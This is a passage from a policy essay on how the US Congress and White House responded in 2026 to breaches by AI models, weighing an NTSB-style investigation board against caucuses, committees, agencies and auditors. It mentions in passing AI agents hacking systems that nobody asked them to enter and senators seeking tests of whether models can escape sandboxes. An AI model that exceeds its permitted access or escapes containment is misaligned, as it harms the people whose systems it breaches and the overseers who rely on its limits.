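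Disagreements over how far to go had surfaced by 11 September (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*), and by the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and added, "I'm frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). After the election he still hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk, but he will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee in January. On 4 December AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which core ideas could become law.

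### A caucus as an investigator

On 19 November Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The announcement cited the breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Whitesides said the caucus wanted "targeted" solutions that would not endanger innovation.

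When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to act as what Lau and colleagues call a "rapid-response body". It would use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes and advise Congress. This is the first part of an accident investigator's job, but the caucus is an informal group without an investigator's power to issue subpoenas or take custody of evidence. After another breach, it would depend on what the company chose to share. Its advantage is speed, since members, including those who do not sit on the relevant committees, could hear from several experts within days.

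### Which features of the model persuaded them

Familiarity with the NTSB, the model for the CSRB, probably helped the idea of an investigator for AI incidents. Many senators know the agency well because the Commerce Committee holds hearings on its work. At one such hearing in the 2023–2024 Congress (*Senate Hearing 118-696*), Cantwell called it "the Nation's safety watchdog". Cruz, Klobuchar, Markey and John Hickenlooper, who all later took up AI safety, attended, as did JD Vance, now the vice-president.

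The hearing was about transport, though, so it cannot show that the NTSB influenced their views on AI. Markey's published explanation of his proposed board, as Johnson quotes it, does not mention aviation. He says the public is learning details "piecemeal" and companies have little incentive to disclose their failures. Senator Mark Warner advocated an NTSB-style panel for cyberattacks years ago, but the main safety proposal in his July 2026 AI framework, as Crowell & Moring describe it, is a testing process led by NIST.

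There is better evidence that officials liked an investigator without rulemaking power. Markey's office calls his board "non-regulatory", according to ExecutiveGov, and the ROOT CAUSE Act would also withhold regulatory authority. In a speech praising the NTSB, *The NTSB Is a Critical Agency That Does Vital Work*, Cruz stressed that the agency has no regulatory authority over transport safety. This feature probably makes a board easier for Republicans to support while their president opposes AI regulation. Representative Morgan Luttrell, the Republican sponsor of the ROOT CAUSE Act, gave a different reason, calling cyber "the next phase in the evolution of warfare" and citing increasingly sophisticated adversaries, as Infosecurity Magazine reports.

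Officials disagree about blame. Both board bills would bar investigators from assigning liability. But Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have a bill that would let victims sue over hacks by AI agents, as does Trahan, and Hawley has also suggested making developers criminally liable. These proposals could coexist with a board, just as lawsuits against airlines coexist with accident investigations, but they show that not everyone in Congress is persuaded by the promise of a blame-free inquiry.

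Luttrell found a Democratic partner for his board, but this is not strong evidence of the analogy's appeal, because other AI safety bills also drew support from both parties. The kill switch bill and the original FRONTIER Act, which would both give the government power over developers, had Republican and Democratic sponsors. In November Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, joined Beyer and another Democrat, Sara Jacobs, in outlining a bill with civil penalties for violations. The breaches seem to have made several kinds of AI safety bill easier to support.

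The caucus's name and its promise to protect innovation clearly echo advocates' claim that safety would help companies sell AI. Public concern was probably the stronger influence. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The caucus noted in its announcement that 43 percent of voters trusted neither party to manage AI, which gives members of both parties a reason to show that they can manage it. Interviews with congressional staff would test these explanations better than press statements.

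### The institutions officials chose

| Institution | Who turned to it | Intended job | Main difference from an independent investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Luttrell and Torres | House a new investigations board | Also issues cybersecurity orders |
| CAISI | Obernolte | Test frontier models | Tests models instead of investigating accidents |
| NSA | President Trump; Gottheimer and Lawler | Assess dangerous capabilities before release | An intelligence agency with a classified benchmark |
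| Commerce secretary | Senate negotiators; Anthropic | Demand proof of safety, or seek a court order | A political appointee |
| Congressional committees | Hawley; House Democrats | Question companies and obtain documents | Priorities change with the chair and the majority |
| State offices | California, New York, Utah | Receive reports or supervise products and auditors | Limited to what state law covers |
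| Private auditors | Trahan and Obernolte; California; the White House accord | Check developers' safety practices | Developers often choose or pay them |

Most of these institutions already exist, so officials can use them sooner than a new agency. Senators Cantwell and Mike Rounds took this approach in October when they asked the administration to have federal agencies set standards and test whether models can escape sandboxes, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. Existing agencies also have other duties and answer to political leaders. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick influenced his decisions about a company suspected of smuggling chips. The department says it followed proper procedure. An AI investigator that reported to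 the same office would face similar suspicion.

Congressional committees are stronger than the NTSB in one respect. Legal 500's *The Cyber Crossfire* (2026) explains that Congress generally does not accept that common-law privileges, such as the one protecting a client's conversations with a lawyer, limit what it can obtain. Committees have opened high-profile inquiries into more than a dozen cyber incidents in recent years. These inquiries often follow press coverage that may be inaccurate, and they concentrate on what the company did wrong. The article sensibly advises companies to plan for such an inquiry from the outset, but an engineer preparing for a hostile hearing is unlikely to volunteer a mistake.

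Control of the committees is also about to change. On election day Markey joked that Congress would need "new forests for all of the subpoenas". Hickenlooper wants a select committee to consolidate the work on AI, but Cruz said taking it from existing committees "makes no sense". According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming Democratic chairs in the House have lobbied against a similar panel to protect their jurisdictions. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee. Schumer has not said what he prefers. Chairs who are reluctant to share the subject with one another may also be reluctant to leave major investigations to an outside agency.

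States have gone furthest in using private auditors. In September California's governor signed one law requiring a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models by 2028, and another creating a register of AI auditors by 2029. These auditors would assess models and practices at many companies, but would have no general duty to explain a particular accident.

None of these institutions is the independent investigator that advocates requested. Markey's proposed board comes closest. No more than three of its five members could belong to the same party, and its staff would include engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts. But it would concentrate on federal systems and critical infrastructure, according to Johnson, and lawyers could argue about whether a site that hosts AI models qualifies. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has proposed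 an independent AI safety agency with mandatory reporting of breaches.

### The White House's objection

On 14 September President Trump said the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, and that restrictions could help China. He has dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces" and encourages "self-policing". The accord he signed with six technology executives that month relies largely on voluntary internal and external audits.

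The administration has intervened when it wanted to, as it did with Anthropic in June. It seems to object to permanent duties set by Congress, since export controls and voluntary agreements leave the president free to decide case by case.

At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, said he wanted to know where "existing laws are inadequate" before considering new ones. He cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Johnson (2026) points out in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that criminal liability under that law requires a specific intent to gain unauthorised access. In many of the reported cases, nobody had asked the agent to break in anywhere.

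Burlison also asked what use a rule would be if Congress needed two or three years to write it and the technology had changed by then. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but it has less force against creating an investigator, because the law that did so would not need to describe any particular model.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the same hearing that the breaches "trace back to human decisions" about sandboxes, credentials and supervision. He wanted agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to use their existing powers more aggressively. OpenAI's own account of the warnings its staff received supports his claim about the cause, but an agency would still have to find out who made the decisions and what they knew.

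The new Democratic majorities cannot easily override a veto. Lau and colleagues put them at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to reach two-thirds.

### A board in place of rules

Supporters of binding rules have reason to worry that Congress will create a weak board and then do nothing more. A board that cannot regulate or assign liability is one of the few AI safety measures that Trump might sign, and it would give members something to show voters. Hickenlooper has admitted that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything". At the December hearing, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, said Congress "must place mandatory guardrails" on developers, including testing before release, reports to regulators and access for independent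 evaluators.

The slow response to the NTSB's recommendations after the Washington collision gives some support to this worry, and an AI board would start without the NTSB's reputation.

Still, an investigator could make binding rules more likely. Lawmakers who wanted them drew heavily on METR and Redwood's limited review, and a board with subpoena power could give them much more. It could also answer Burlison's question by showing which existing laws applied to each breach.
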